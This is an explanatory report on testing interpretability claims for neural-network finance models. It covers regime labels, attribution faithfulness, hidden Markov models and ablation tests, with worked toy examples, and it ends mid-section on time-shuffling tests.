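# Evaluating interpretability claims for deep learning in finance

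## What it means to call a finance model interpretable

Banks, funds and lenders use machine-learning models to forecast returns, set portfolio weights and decide who gets a loan. Many of these models are neural networks, whose calculations involve too many numbers for anyone to read as a line of reasoning. Risk committees and investors are reluctant to rely on calculations they cannot follow, so developers often attach an explanation to each output and describe the model as interpretable.

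For one stock, a report from such a model might give a forecast return of 0.5% over the next week, the regime "calm", and contributions of 45% from momentum, 30% from volatility and 25% from trading volume. A regime is a period in which markets are usually assumed to follow one statistical pattern. The regime label is the name or number that the model or its owner gives to the current regime. A feature is an input variable of the model. An attribution is a number that some method assigns to a feature for its part in one output, and a feature share is that number as a percentage of the total.

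Published systems produce similar output. *KASPER* (2025) describes a neural network for stock prediction that has separate feature attributions for each of three regimes, numbered 0, 1 and 2. A feature named OC_spread, which carries information about the direction of price moves, has an attribution of 0.016 in Regime 0 and 0.083 in Regime 2.

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training changes the parameters step by step until the formula's forecasts come close to the outcomes in past data. A formula with enough parameters can also reproduce chance patterns in that data, so a close fit is weak evidence that it will forecast well. Better evidence comes from its performance out of sample, on data that played no part in training. In *Regime-Gated Residual Mixture-of-Experts for Cross-Sectional Volatility Forecasting*, Ye (2026) used networks to forecast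 volatility, the size of price swings, rather than returns. Ye trained and tuned them on two years of data for 1,027 US stocks, tested them on the next quarter, then moved the window forward by a quarter and repeated the process. Thirty rounds produced about 1.9 million out-of-sample forecasts between April 2018 and October 2025.

### A toy model

Networks that adapt to regimes often consist of experts, which are sub-networks that each make a forecast, and a gate that sets how much each expert counts. Ye's main network has four experts, which correct a base forecast, and a gate that takes in the stock's features and two measures of volatility. An example with two experts and two features is enough to show the principle, and it is small enough for a reader to check every number by hand.

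Let m be the trend, meaning the asset's recent return, and let v be its volatility on a scale from 0 to 1. One expert forecasts 2m, so it expects the trend to continue at double strength. The other forecasts −m, a reversal. The gate gives the reversal expert the weight v and the trend expert the rest, 1 − v:

forecast = (1 − v) × 2m + v × (−m) = m(2 − 3v)

All the weight is on the trend expert in a perfectly calm market (v = 0) and shifts to the reversal expert as volatility rises to its highest level (v = 1). If m = 1 and v = 0.5, the experts forecast 2 and −1, each has half the weight, and the result is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The forecast shrinks as volatility rises, reaches zero at v = 2/3, and then turns negative for a rising asset.

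In this model, volatility affects the forecast only through the multiplier on trend. If m is zero, the forecast is zero for any v. The formula alone therefore does not determine how much of the 0.5 to attribute to trend and how much to volatility. Assigning each feature a share requires a further convention.

### Four claims in one report

A reader who takes a report of this kind at face value accepts four claims: that the label drives the forecast, that the reported shares describe the computation, that the pattern the model uses exists in the market, and that the evidence justifies committing money. Each claim needs different evidence, and developers seldom separate them.

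Whether the label drives the forecast depends on how the developer built the model. *RegimeFolio* (Zhang, Goel and colleagues, 2025) sorts trading days into low, medium and high volatility by the VIX, an index of the volatility that option prices imply for US stocks. It trains separate forecasters (collections of decision trees, not neural networks) for each group, so the label must affect the forecast. Another developer may compute the label with a separate rule and display it beside a forecast that never used it. A gate that learns its own weights falls somewhere between these cases, and testing it requires ablation, which means removing or replacing the part that the label supposedly stands for and checking whether the forecast changes accordingly. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026), a study of the gate in a type of network called Mamba,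 reports that an apparent classification of market regimes was an artifact of leakage between the labels and the features, together with an extra training signal.

The claim that the shares describe the computation also concerns only the model, so a tester can examine it without knowing whether any forecast came true. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires that the attributions predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens to the output when someone changes the inputs. It also requires that the changed inputs be of a kind that appeared in training. This second condition matters for market data because it is easy to construct a combination, such as crash-level volatility with the trading volume of a quiet holiday, on which the network's behaviour means very little.

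Even if both of these claims hold, they do not show that the model's pattern exists in real markets. The toy model's formula is fully visible and can be explained correctly in one line, but it contains no information about whether real assets continue their trends in calm periods and reverse them in turbulent ones. Evidence for that pattern has to come from out-of-sample forecasts, with labels that use only information available at the time, and preferably from a second market as well. Ye repeated the US experiment on 1,552 Japanese stocks and found similar gains. However, the US panel includes only companies that stayed listed to the end of the sample, so it is weaker evidence about companies that failed.

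A real pattern can still be a bad investment if it is too small to cover trading costs or brings losses the investor cannot tolerate. Justifying an investment therefore requires returns after costs, the size of the worst losses, a comparison with a simpler method and an estimate of how much of the result could be luck. *From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios* (2026) provides some of this evidence. The study defines each regime from information available before the trading day and reports net Sharpe ratios, which divide a strategy's excess return by its volatility. It then tests the improvements by resampling the record 4,999 times in blocks of five trading days, since neighbouring days are not independent. This is considerably more evidence than a list of shares could provide, though the test still uses historical prices.

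"Capital" has two senses here. For an investor, it is the money in the strategy. For a bank, it is also regulatory capital, the shareholders' funds that the bank must hold against its risks, and some banks use their own models to calculate the required amount. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) mentions that the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has used machine learning for this in credit risk. The ECB (2025), the euro area's central bank and banking supervisor, clarified the use of machine learning in such models in its revised guide to them. A fund with a bad model loses its clients' money, while a bank with a bad capital model may have too little capital to absorb its losses, which could also harm depositors and the public.

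### What authorities mean by the words

A reader cannot tell from the word "interpretable" which of these claims a developer is making, and official definitions are of limited help because they conflict. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards institute, connects explainability with a system's mechanisms, or "how" it reached a decision, and interpretability with "why" it did so and what the output means to the user. ISO/IEC (2025) instead define explainability as the property that lets a given audience comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour, and they acknowledge "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note in their collection of official definitions that IBM reverses NIST's usage, with interpretability referring to the inner workings and explainability to the reasons. NIST is revising its framework, so its wording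 may change. A firm that has to show its model is "explainable" should find out whose definition applies before it chooses a method.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) calls a model interpretable if a person can predict, audit or modify its behaviour from its structure alone, and this report uses the word in the same sense. The toy model has this built-in interpretability. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training, and the model itself may remain opaque. This report uses "explainability" only where an authority does, and in that authority's sense.

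Access to the parameters does not make a model interpretable. ISO/IEC note in their draft specification that people usually cannot understand a structure of millions of parameters, even when they can see all of it. Gate-and-expert networks are partly interpretable. An analyst can read from the gate that one expert had 60% of the weight, but that expert may itself be a neural network, and the weight does not show how it uses its inputs.

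### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation accurately describes what the model computes. Plausibility is the degree to which the explanation makes sense to a person, whether or not it is faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that researchers often confuse the two, and illustrates the harm with an imaginary system that explains its answers by highlighting parts of a text. The system highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users make better decisions because the sensible-looking highlights go with the correct answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached any answer.

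Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality. Anyone who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. So a portfolio manager who finds "momentum 45%" reasonable has not tested whether it is faithful to the model. *KASPER* counts its attributions' agreement with established financial theory in their favour, and recommends different trading strategies for each regime. That agreement is evidence that the attributions are plausible. The figures should also be read with some caution, since the attribution of 0.016 in Regime 0 has a margin of plus or minus 0.014.

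Financial theory can help economists judge whether a pattern that a model uses is real. If a faithful explanation shows that a forecast depends on the alphabetical order of company names, for example, an economist has good reason to doubt the pattern. But somebody must first establish that the explanation is faithful, because otherwise the economist may be assessing a relationship that the model does not use.

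Built-in interpretability also needs testing. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim until someone has verified it. Their example is attention, a mechanism that weights the words a language network reads. Researchers at first took these weights as a ready-made explanation, but later experiments cast doubt on that. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, because explanations are approximations and lose information. They would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use.

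How faithfully an explanation reflects a model is hard to measure because common tests can disagree. One test keeps only the features that the explanation marks as important and checks whether the output stays the same. Another deletes those features and checks whether the output changes. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that these tests can rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders. Consider a model that approves a loan if either of two income measures is high, and an applicant for whom both are. An explanation that names only one measure passes the first test but fails the second, because the other measure is still enough for approval. US law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the principal reasons, so the choice of test can affect which reasons count as accurate. Shanklin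 and colleagues argue that auditors must justify that choice based on the explanation's purpose.

### Why finance is a hard case

Overlapping inputs like those two income measures are normal in finance. Volatility, trading volume and recent losses tend to rise together in a crash, and a network can rely on any of them and produce nearly the same forecasts. Attribution methods therefore need a definition of what it means for one feature to be absent while the features correlated with it are present. Shapley values, for instance, average a feature's effect over all orders of adding features, and Sarpong and Commey point out that two standard versions generally give different results unless the features are independent. Two analysts can therefore credit a feature with different shares of the same forecast even if both calculate correctly.

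The signals are also weak. Returns are mostly noise to a forecaster, and a worthless model can look slightly better than chance for years. Even for volatility, which is much easier to forecast, Ye describes predictive gains as often small. Ye measures accuracy with an information coefficient, here the daily rank correlation across stocks between forecast and realised volatility. The network with regime variables in its gate averaged 0.5469, and a plain network of similar capacity averaged 0.5421. When Ye took the regime variables out of the gate, the score was still 0.5466. The gate could presumably recover much of the same information from each stock's own past volatility. Nobody could tell from the accuracy score whether the network was using the variables behind its regime-based explanation.

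Changing markets limit both the evidence for an explanation and how long it stays valid. Ye's 1.9 million forecasts cover only about 1,900 trading days and a single pandemic crash, so their evidence about behaviour in a crisis comes from very few crises. Developers retrain models as markets change, and each retraining produces new parameters. Chance can also affect the result. In Ye's experiments, a standard gate-and-expert network became unstable in 24 of 30 runs that differed only in their random starting values. An explanation therefore applies to one trained network, and a risk team cannot assume that it will hold for next quarter's version of the same design.

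Later returns provide a noisy check on a forecast, but there is usually no known true answer against which to check an explanation of a real network. *DeepFaith* (2025) calls this difficulty fundamental to the field. Researchers instead use indirect tests that change the inputs and observe the output. Because these tests rest on different assumptions, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem. The toy model is useful because its formula is known, which lets anyone compare what a label or a share implies with what m(2 − 3v) does.

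## How market regime labels are made

Every regime label comes from a rule or model that somebody chose, because there is no official record of which regime a market was in on a given day. Developers mostly use volatility thresholds, clustering, hidden Markov models or the gate of a mixture-of-experts network. A few ask a language model to pick the label, as *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) does for volatility. The method determines what a label such as "calm" can mean in a report.

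### Volatility thresholds

The simplest rule compares a measure of volatility with a cut-off. *Bitcoin Price Direction Prediction via Regime-Aware Multi-Modal Fusion* (2026) splits days at the median volatility, partly because practitioners can interpret that rule directly. A median split labels half of the days volatile, however turbulent the period was.

RegimeFolio, the system of Zhang and colleagues, compares the VIX with its values over a rolling window of 252 trading days, about a year, and calls the top third "high volatility". Its two cut-offs therefore move over time. They averaged 17.8 and 23.1 between 2020 and 2024, but a VIX of 20 could count as high after a quiet year and as low after a turbulent one.

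A threshold on the VIX also describes the whole market, while a model may depend on something narrower. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) points out that a shift in investment themes can make a stock-ranking model fail while the VIX stays low.

### Clustering

Clustering groups days with similar features and needs no cut-off. In k-means, the most common version, the developer chooses the number of groups, K. The algorithm places K centres among the data, assigns each day to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average of its days. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. *Clustering Market Regimes using the Wasserstein Distance* (Horvath, Issa and Muguruza, 2021) adapted the method to group stretches of time by their whole distribution of returns.

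Ordinary k-means ignores the order of the days, so its labels can flip back and forth. Shu and Mulvey (2024), in *Dynamic Factor Allocation Leveraging Regime-Switching Signals*, used a jump model, which adds a charge for every switch. It chooses the states sₜ and centres θ that minimise

Σₜ ½‖xₜ − θ(sₜ)‖² + λ × (number of switches)

where xₜ holds the features of day t. The first part measures how far each day lies from the centre of its group. With λ = 0 the method is k-means, and with a large enough λ every day falls into a single regime. On data for value stocks from 2012 to 2024, k-means switched unrealistically often, while the jump model found long periods in which these stocks beat or trailed the market. That persistence is partly a finding about the market and partly a result of the charge, which the researchers normally tuned by the performance of a hypothetical trading strategy.

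### Hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model (HMM) treats the regime as an unobserved state that generates the data. Each of its K states has its own distribution of returns or other features. A transition matrix A contains the probability Aⱼₖ that the market moves from state j today to state k tomorrow. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state, however long that state has lasted. *Multi-Scale Markov Switching GARCH* (2026) uses three states, Calm, Turbulent and Crisis. It acknowledges the Markov assumption as a limitation, because earlier research found that how long a regime in US economic growth had lasted affected its chance of ending.

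Once the developer has fitted the distributions and the matrix, each day's label takes two steps, which Lee (2026), in *Source Exclusion in Regime-Gated Forecasting*, sets out as formulas. Let fₜ(k) be the filtered probability of state k, meaning its probability given the data up to and including day t. The first step predicts today's state from yesterday's probabilities, and the second corrects the prediction with today's data:

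pₜ(k) = Σⱼ fₜ₋₁(j) × Aⱼₖ

fₜ(k) = pₜ(k) × Lₜ(k) / Σₘ pₜ(m) × Lₜ(m)

Lₜ(k) is the likelihood of today's data in state k. Suppose daily returns have a mean of zero in both states, with a standard deviation of 1% in the calm state and 3% in the turbulent state. The calm state lasts into the next day with probability 0.95, and the turbulent state with probability 0.90. If the filtered probability of calm was 0.90 yesterday, the predicted probability for today is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.865. The market then falls by 3%. The likelihood of that fall is about 0.0044 in the calm state and 0.081 in the turbulent state, so the probability of turbulence rises from 0.135 to about 0.74. A report that shows only the most likely state would change from "calm" to "turbulent" and omit the 26% probability of calm.

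### Learned gates

The gate in Ye's volatility network produces four positive weights that add up to one, and the forecast is

base forecast + Σₖ πₖ × rₖ(x)

where πₖ is the weight of expert k and rₖ(x) is its correction. The formula contains no regime label. A label appears only when somebody looks at the weights and decides, for example, that expert 3 is the crisis expert.

Two features of the design make it doubtful that the gate's weights identify market regimes. The gate uses each stock's features, so two stocks can have different weights, and therefore different "regimes", on the same day. Training also penalises the network if the average weights stray far from a quarter each. Crises fill much less than a quarter of most market histories, so an expert whose average weight is near a quarter probably also gets weight outside crises. Ye also tried hard routing, which sends each forecast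 to a single expert and so gives a cleaner label, but its forecasts were consistently worse.

### Where the label sits

A regime label can be an input to the forecasting model, a switch inside it, or a comment that the developer adds afterwards. Labels from thresholds, clusters and hidden Markov models can be used in any of these ways, so the labeling method alone doesn't show how a label is used. In a mixture-of-experts model, the gate is a switch by design, but the name that someone gives to an expert is still a comment.

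Ye's comparison shows that the effect of regime information depends on where it enters the model. When Ye fed the two regime variables to a plain network as ordinary inputs, its average information coefficient fell from 0.5421 to 0.5378, and all 30 training runs became unstable, compared with 3 without the variables. Using the same variables in the gate did not cause these problems.

RegimeFolio uses its label to select the forecaster. Lee uses the predicted state probabilities to weight several regressions. *Information Flow and Market Risk* (2026) uses its labels only to break down forecasting errors. It fits a two-state model to the full series for each stock and sorts the errors by state, but the forecasting models never receive the states. The study discloses this and warns that its breakdown does not demonstrate a usable strategy for timing regimes.

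A regime label can drive a forecast only if the model uses it as an input or a switch, and ablation is needed to test whether it does. A label that serves only as a comment on the results can still help readers see when the model performs badly. But with such a label, it is false to say that "the model turned defensive because the market entered a crisis", however well the dates match.

### The number of regimes and their names

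In all four methods, someone chooses either the number of regimes or the rule that selects it. *Gradient boosting in Markov-switching generalized additive models for location, scale and shape* (2017) reports that most published Markov-switching regressions assume two states without critical reasoning. The usual alternative is to use an information criterion, a score that rewards fit and penalises complexity. The same paper warns that these criteria tend to select too many states, because extra states absorb structure the model has missed. Researchers therefore often overrule them. *State-dependent marginal emission factors with autoregressive components* (2026), a study of electricity emissions, uses two states even though three scored better, because one of the three covered less than 1% of the data and was hard to interpret. That choice is reasonable, but it means the number of regimes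 reflects the researchers' judgement as well as the data.

There may also be no separate regimes to count. Thawait (2026), in *Latent Continuum of Regimes in Limit Order Book Dynamics*, notes that a clustering algorithm returns groups even if the data have no gaps. Thawait examined 987 trading days of buy and sell orders for a European stock-index future, in windows of 30 to 60 seconds. The market's condition varied mostly along a single scale of stress, which accounted for about 84% to 85% of the variation, and comparisons across 17 methods consistently favoured a continuum. Dividing the scale into as many as 27 bands improved the fit to past data, but the finer bands failed on later data. The undivided scale kept its predictive information, so the loss came from dividing it. These results show that "the market entered the stressed regime" may mean only that a continuous measure crossed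 a threshold. They cover one contract over four years and very short windows, so they do not rule out distinct regimes over months or decades.

People then name the states. *Market Regime-Based Multi-Asset Portfolio Optimization Using Nested Clustered Optimization* (2026) ranks three fitted states by their average equity return and calls them bullish, sideways and bearish. This rule would call the lowest-ranked state "bearish" even if shares had risen in all three. Shu and Mulvey mention that both of their states sometimes have positive average returns, in which case "bull" and "bear" may not be clearly distinct.

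Regime names can also mislead when the model is working as intended. In *Bull and Bear Markets During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), a four-state model assigned a probability of 0.824 to a "bear rally" in late November 2020, although US shares had been rising since April. The label mostly reflected volatility, which was still too high for the model's typical bull market, but an investor who knew only the name might have expected the rise to end.

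### Labels that use later data

Historical charts of regimes usually look cleaner than anything an investor could have seen at the time. One reason is smoothing, which estimates each day's state from the whole data set, including later days. In the two-state example above, the filtered probability of turbulence was 0.74 on the day of the 3% fall, so a trader using the label that evening would have treated the market as turbulent. If the next day's return is zero, the smoothed probability for the day of the fall drops to 0.54. After a second day of zero return, it drops to 0.40, and the chart then shows the day of the fall as calm.

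Shu and Mulvey report that their real-time labels usually switch about twice as often as the labels fitted to past data. *ASRI* (2026), which presents a risk index for cryptocurrency markets, uses smoothed probabilities to describe past regimes and recommends filtered probabilities for live use.

Lee points out that even a filter leaks future information if the developer estimated its parameters, or scaled its inputs, using the full period. Thresholds can leak in the same way. *Multiplicative Contractions, Additive Recoveries* (2026) defines a stress month as one with the VIX above 29.1, the 90th percentile of its whole sample. This threshold is reasonable for describing history, but nobody could have calculated it in 2008. A backtest (a simulation on past data) that traded on such a label would overstate the label's value.

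### Label switching and Boukardagha's portfolio

The numbering of an HMM's states is arbitrary. If states 1 and 2 are swapped along with their parameters, the model fits the data as well as before. A developer who refits the model every day may find that yesterday's state 1 is today's state 2, even though the market hasn't changed. Statisticians call this label switching. A rule such as "sell shares in state 2" would then apply to the wrong regime.

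In *Explainable Regime-Aware Investing*, Boukardagha (2026) designed a portfolio system around this problem. The system divides money each day among the S&P 500, bonds, gold, oil and the US dollar. Its features for each asset are the daily return, the 60-day volatility and the 20-day average return, which makes 15 numbers a day. The system repeatedly refits an HMM to past data, and each state is a normal distribution over those 15 numbers.

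The system can change the number of states. At intervals, for instance weekly, it fits HMMs with different numbers of states and scores each by the probability it assigned to the next day's data over a recent period, minus a penalty for complexity. It then keeps the HMM with the best score. The published algorithm fits each candidate to a history that includes the scoring days, so the scores are not fully out of sample and may favour extra states.

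To keep identities stable, the system compares each fitted state with a fixed set of templates and gives it the identity of the nearest one. The measure of nearness is the 2-Wasserstein distance between normal distributions, which for a single variable is

W² = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

where μ is a mean and σ a standard deviation. The full version uses covariance matrices, which also capture how the features move together. Suppose the calm template has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the turbulent template has −0.2 and 3. After refitting, state 1 has a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 2.8. Its squared distance is 3.28 from calm and 0.05 from turbulent, so it counts as turbulent whatever its number. Each template then moves slightly towards the states matched with it.

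This prevents arbitrary label swaps, but the number of templates is fixed, so an entirely new kind of crisis would get the label of the most similar old regime. The templates also drift, so "Regime A" can gradually come to mean something else.

The system weights the templates' means and covariances by their current probabilities and passes the result to an optimiser, which balances expected return against variance and penalises trading. Boukardagha compared it with two passive portfolios and with a nearest-neighbour method, which bases its estimates on the past days most similar to today:

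| Strategy | Sharpe ratio | Largest fall from a peak |
|---|---|---|
| HMM with templates | 2.18 | 5.43% |
| Nearest neighbours | 1.81 | 12.52% |
| Equal weights | 1.59 | 9.87% |
| S&P 500 | 1.18 | 14.62% |

The HMM portfolio also turned over 0.8% of its value on an average day, compared with 57% for the nearest-neighbour portfolio. Returns are calculated without deducting trading costs, which makes little difference to the HMM result but considerably overstates the nearest-neighbour one.

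The HMM portfolio's lead over equal weights, a Sharpe ratio of 2.18 against 1.59, is uncertain. The regime tables cover 680 trading days, and a Sharpe ratio over that period has a standard error of roughly 0.6, about the size of the lead, though some of the error cancels out in the comparison because the two portfolios share assets. The HMM portfolio also held only 0.4% in oil on average, while the equal-weight portfolio held 20%. Some of the advantage may come from avoiding oil, which an investor could do without identifying regimes. A fixed portfolio with the HMM portfolio's average weights would have been a better comparison.

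Boukardagha calls the model explainable because one can "interpret the regimes based on asset performance". To do this, Boukardagha calculates each asset's Sharpe ratio within each regime over the test period and then describes the pattern. Regime A, with 222 days, is named "Balanced Risk-On Expansion". Regime E, which appeared shortly after the share sell-off of early 2025 and lasted 14 days, is named "Equity Stress with Commodity Cushion". The S&P 500's annualised Sharpe ratio over those 14 days was −2.28, but with so few days the standard error is above 4, so the figure can hardly support a general description of the regime.

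The regime probabilities affect the portfolio because they enter the formula for its weights. The experiments test the performance and smoothness of the whole system, but they do not test the regime names. They also do not isolate the effect of the templates, because they include no comparison with the same HMM without templates. Testing the names would require fixing them in one period and checking whether the assets behaved as the names imply in the next.

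### What identifiability results prove

A model is identifiable if only one set of regimes and dynamics could have produced the data's probability distribution. Otherwise, two contradictory regime histories might fit equally well, and there would be little point in interpreting either.

*On the Identifiability of Regime-Switching Models with Multi-Lag Dependencies* (Balsells-Rodas, Matsui and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a broad class of Markov switching models, the distribution of the data determines the number of regimes and the behaviour of each, apart from how the regimes are numbered. Markov switching models are HMMs whose observed values also depend directly on earlier values. The theorem assumes normally distributed noise, regimes that differ from one another, and means and covariances that are analytic (very smooth) functions of recent values. *Identifiable Markov Switching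 Models with Instantaneous Effects and Exponential Families* (Hulsman, Balsells-Rodas and Magliacane, 2026) extends the approach to other kinds of noise and to variables that affect each other within the same time step.

These results are substantial, but they support a regime label in a report only indirectly. They assume that the data come from a model of the given class, so they cannot show that a market has regimes. They concern the exact distribution of the data, while an analyst has a limited sample and an algorithm that may find a poor fit. They identify regimes only up to renumbering, so label switching remains, and they do not determine what the regimes should be called. Hulsman and colleagues also assume that the observed data do not influence the regime, and concede that this may be unrealistic. The assumption is especially doubtful in markets, where falling prices can force indebted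 investors to sell, which can help cause a crisis.

Balsells-Rodas and colleagues also showed that the regimes a model finds depend heavily on the form of the data. They trained a three-regime model on ten years of daily prices for 100 US stocks, once using log returns and once using log prices, and plotted the regimes against the S&P 500. The returns produced short regimes of low, medium and high volatility, with a long high-volatility spell in March 2020. The prices produced longer phases that resembled bull markets and flat or falling ones. The two versions contain almost the same information, because a log return is the change in the log price. Neither set of regimes is wrong, but a report that gives "the" market regime has to specify which kind it is.

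Different methods can assign different regimes to the same data. Hulsman and colleagues applied several methods to 5,786 trading days of US stock-factor returns and Apple's share returns. Their own method found two main regimes, which corresponded to low and high values of the VIX. The other methods produced regime histories that were hard to connect with market events. This makes the regimes from their method more plausible, but their accuracy can't be checked because nobody knows the true regimes.

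Simulated data have true regimes, so researchers can score the labels against them. Because the state numbers are arbitrary, researchers first match the estimated states to the true ones in whichever way gives the highest score. Hulsman and colleagues warn that this matching probably inflates accuracy. For example, with two regimes and ten days, labels from coin tosses agree with the truth on half of the days on average, but the average rises to 62% if the scorer can swap the two labels whenever that raises the score.

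In their hardest simulation, which had three regimes, their own method scored 91% on accuracy and an existing method called CASTOR scored 48%. The adjusted Rand index, which compares two groupings regardless of how the groups are named and is about zero for chance agreement, was 0.85 for their method and 0.01 for CASTOR, so CASTOR's labels matched the true regimes barely better than chance. An accuracy figure for regime labels therefore needs a chance-corrected score beside it.

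## Testing whether a regime label explains the forecast

To find out whether a regime label affects the forecast, a tester has to change the regime information and see how the forecast responds. The weakest test is to remove the regime variables and retrain the model. Stronger tests replace the gate's soft weights with a single label, shuffle the regime information in time, or give the network the regime state from another day.

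### What the label predicts in the toy model

Suppose the developer of the toy model reports "calm" when v is below 0.5 and "crisis" otherwise. With m = 1, someone who knew only the label would expect the trend expert's forecast of 2 in a calm market and the reversal expert's −1 in a crisis, but the actual forecast is 2 − 3v.

| Change in v | Label | Forecast implied by the label | Actual forecast |
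|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.9 | calm to crisis | 2 to −1 | 1.7 to −0.7 |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | calm to crisis | 2 to −1 | 0.65 to 0.35 |
| 0.55 to 0.95 | crisis throughout | −1 throughout | 0.35 to −0.85 |

The large move in volatility changes the forecast about as much as the labels imply. The small move across the threshold changes the label, but it changes the forecast by only 0.3, a tenth of what the labels imply. The last move changes the forecast by 1.2 without changing the label. The forecast stays positive until v reaches 2/3, so for part of the "crisis" range the model still predicts that the trend will continue.

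A developer who compared only very quiet days with very turbulent ones would conclude that the label explains the forecast. A fair test has to include days near the threshold and pairs of days that share a label.

### Removing the regime variables

Ye ran a removal test on the volatility network, which forecasts five trading days ahead. The test used 30 random seeds (sets of starting values) for each version. Ye trained the base network first and froze it, then trained the four experts and the gate. The two regime variables, market volatility and the stock's idiosyncratic volatility (the part that market moves do not explain), entered the network only through the gate.

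Removing the regime variables lowered the mean information coefficient from 0.5469 to 0.5466. Individual runs varied by about 0.0012, so with 30 runs per version, the difference between the means has a standard error of roughly 0.0003. The gain from the variables is about as large as this error, so it could come from random seeds alone. One of the 30 runs without the variables became unstable and none of the runs with them did, but one run is too few to show that the variables improve stability.

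That does not make the state of the market irrelevant to these forecasts, because the gate still sees the stock's own realised volatility over the past 5, 20 and 60 days. A stock's volatility is tied to the two regime variables by an approximate identity:

(stock volatility)² ≈ β² × (market volatility)² + (idiosyncratic volatility)²

where β measures how strongly the stock moves with the market. If β is 1, market volatility is 15% and idiosyncratic volatility is 20%, the stock's own volatility is about 25%. A gate that sees the 25% cannot tell how it divides between the two sources, but it already knows that the stock is turbulent. Ye's ablation therefore shows that the named variables are nearly redundant in this network. To test whether volatility of any kind matters to the gate, Ye would have had to remove the stock's own volatility from it too.

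Retraining also limits the test, because a network trained without the regime variables can learn substitutes for them. It may then perform as well as a network that relies heavily on the variables. Removal with retraining therefore measures whether the variables are useful to a design. To find out whether a finished network uses them, the tester has to intervene on that network.

For a related reason, Ye's larger gains in periods of stress cannot be attributed to regime information alone. The full network beat a plain network of similar capacity by 0.0048 over the whole sample, by 0.0207 on the most volatile tenth of days and by 0.0322 during the 2020 pandemic crisis. The plain network lacks the frozen base and the experts as well as the regime variables, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of those variables. When Ye compared the full network with the version whose gate lacked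 them, the differences in the same period were much smaller. The lead over the plain network was also only 0.0031 in the ten days either side of a regime change, when a regime-aware model might be expected to do especially well.

### Replacing soft weights with one label

A report usually gives one regime label, while a soft gate mixes several experts. If the label fully explains the forecast, forcing the network to use one expert at a time should make the forecasts only slightly worse. Ye tried four ways of doing this, with the same frozen base and number of experts.

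| How the network chose experts | Mean IC |
|---|---|
| Soft gate, all four experts | 0.5469 |
| Learned gate, top expert only | 0.5448 |
| Bands of volatility | 0.5447 |
| Industry sector | 0.5445 |
| Market volatility crossed with idiosyncratic volatility | 0.5435 |

The losses from hard assignment are statistically clear (p < 0.0001) but small, since even the worst version loses only 0.0034.

The most informative result comes from the network that assigns experts by sector. A company's sector rarely changes, so this network has no regime switching, yet it scored almost the same as one that assigns experts by volatility. Under hard assignment, the experts' contribution therefore does not seem to depend much on whether the assignment follows market regimes.

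Ye also examined the soft gate's weights. The largest of the four weights was on average close to 0.25, the value for an even split, and one expert rarely received nearly all the weight. The weights changed with both kinds of volatility, so the gate does respond to market conditions, but it does so by adjusting a blend of experts. Saying "the network switched to its crisis expert" would therefore misdescribe almost every forecast.

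A gate can affect the forecast even when its weights are nearly uniform. If one expert's correction is +100 and another's is −100, moving one percentage point of weight from the first to the second lowers the forecast by 2. The tester therefore has to look at weights and corrections together. The obvious control is a gate fixed at equal weights, which Ye's list of variants does not include.

### Leakage through soft labels

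Soft weights can also carry information that the label's name does not convey, which researchers call leakage. In backtesting, the same word means using future data. Here, the leaked information may be legitimate to use in the forecast, but the explanation omits it.

In the toy model, the label "crisis" covers every volatility v from 0.5 to 1, but the weight on the reversal expert equals v, so the forecast depends on the exact volatility. Printing the weight with the label, as in "crisis, 55%" or "crisis, 95%", would fix the explanation in this case.

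The regime label would not determine the forecast if the weight reflected something other than volatility. Suppose that in turbulent markets a gate gives the reversal expert a weight of 0.9 when trading volume is rising and 0.7 when it is falling. With m = 1, the forecasts are −0.7 and −0.1. Both days are labeled "crisis" with high probability, but the entire difference between the forecasts comes from volume. Ordinary training does not prevent this, because it rewards accurate forecasts, and the gate will use any input that improves them, whatever its output is later called. Ye's gate, for instance, could use any of the stock's ten latest daily returns.

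The gap between Ye's soft gate and the version limited to the top expert (0.5469 against 0.5448) is consistent with leakage, because choosing one expert discards the gradations in the weights. Another plausible cause is that averaging four imperfect corrections tends to cancel some of their errors, even if the weights mean nothing.

A tester can separate the two by keeping the blend and removing only the gradations, replacing each day's weights with the average weights over all days with the same label. In the toy model, if v is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the reversal expert gets 0.25 on every calm day and 0.75 on every crisis day. The forecasts become 1.25 and −0.25. These account for 75% of the variance of the original forecasts, so a reader who sees only the label cannot explain the remaining 25%. The tester can also swap the weights of two days that share a label. If the label contains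 everything that matters about the regime, the forecasts should barely change.

### Shuffling the regime in time

A gate may improve forecasts just by combining two good models, with no help from the regime. Shuffling tests for this by assigning the regime information to the wrong dates while keeping the gate and its inputs. If the forecasts are just as good afterwards, the timing of the regimes did not improve them.

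*FToken* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to forecasts of next-day stock returns. Its system has two branches that read the same table of 158 factors (numerical characteristics such as recent price changes) for every stock. One branch compares stocks, and the other compares factors. A gate weights the two forecasts using the market index's volatility over 20 days and two measures of how the factors vary together over 60 days. The researchers trained the branches, froze them, and then trained the gate on a later period.

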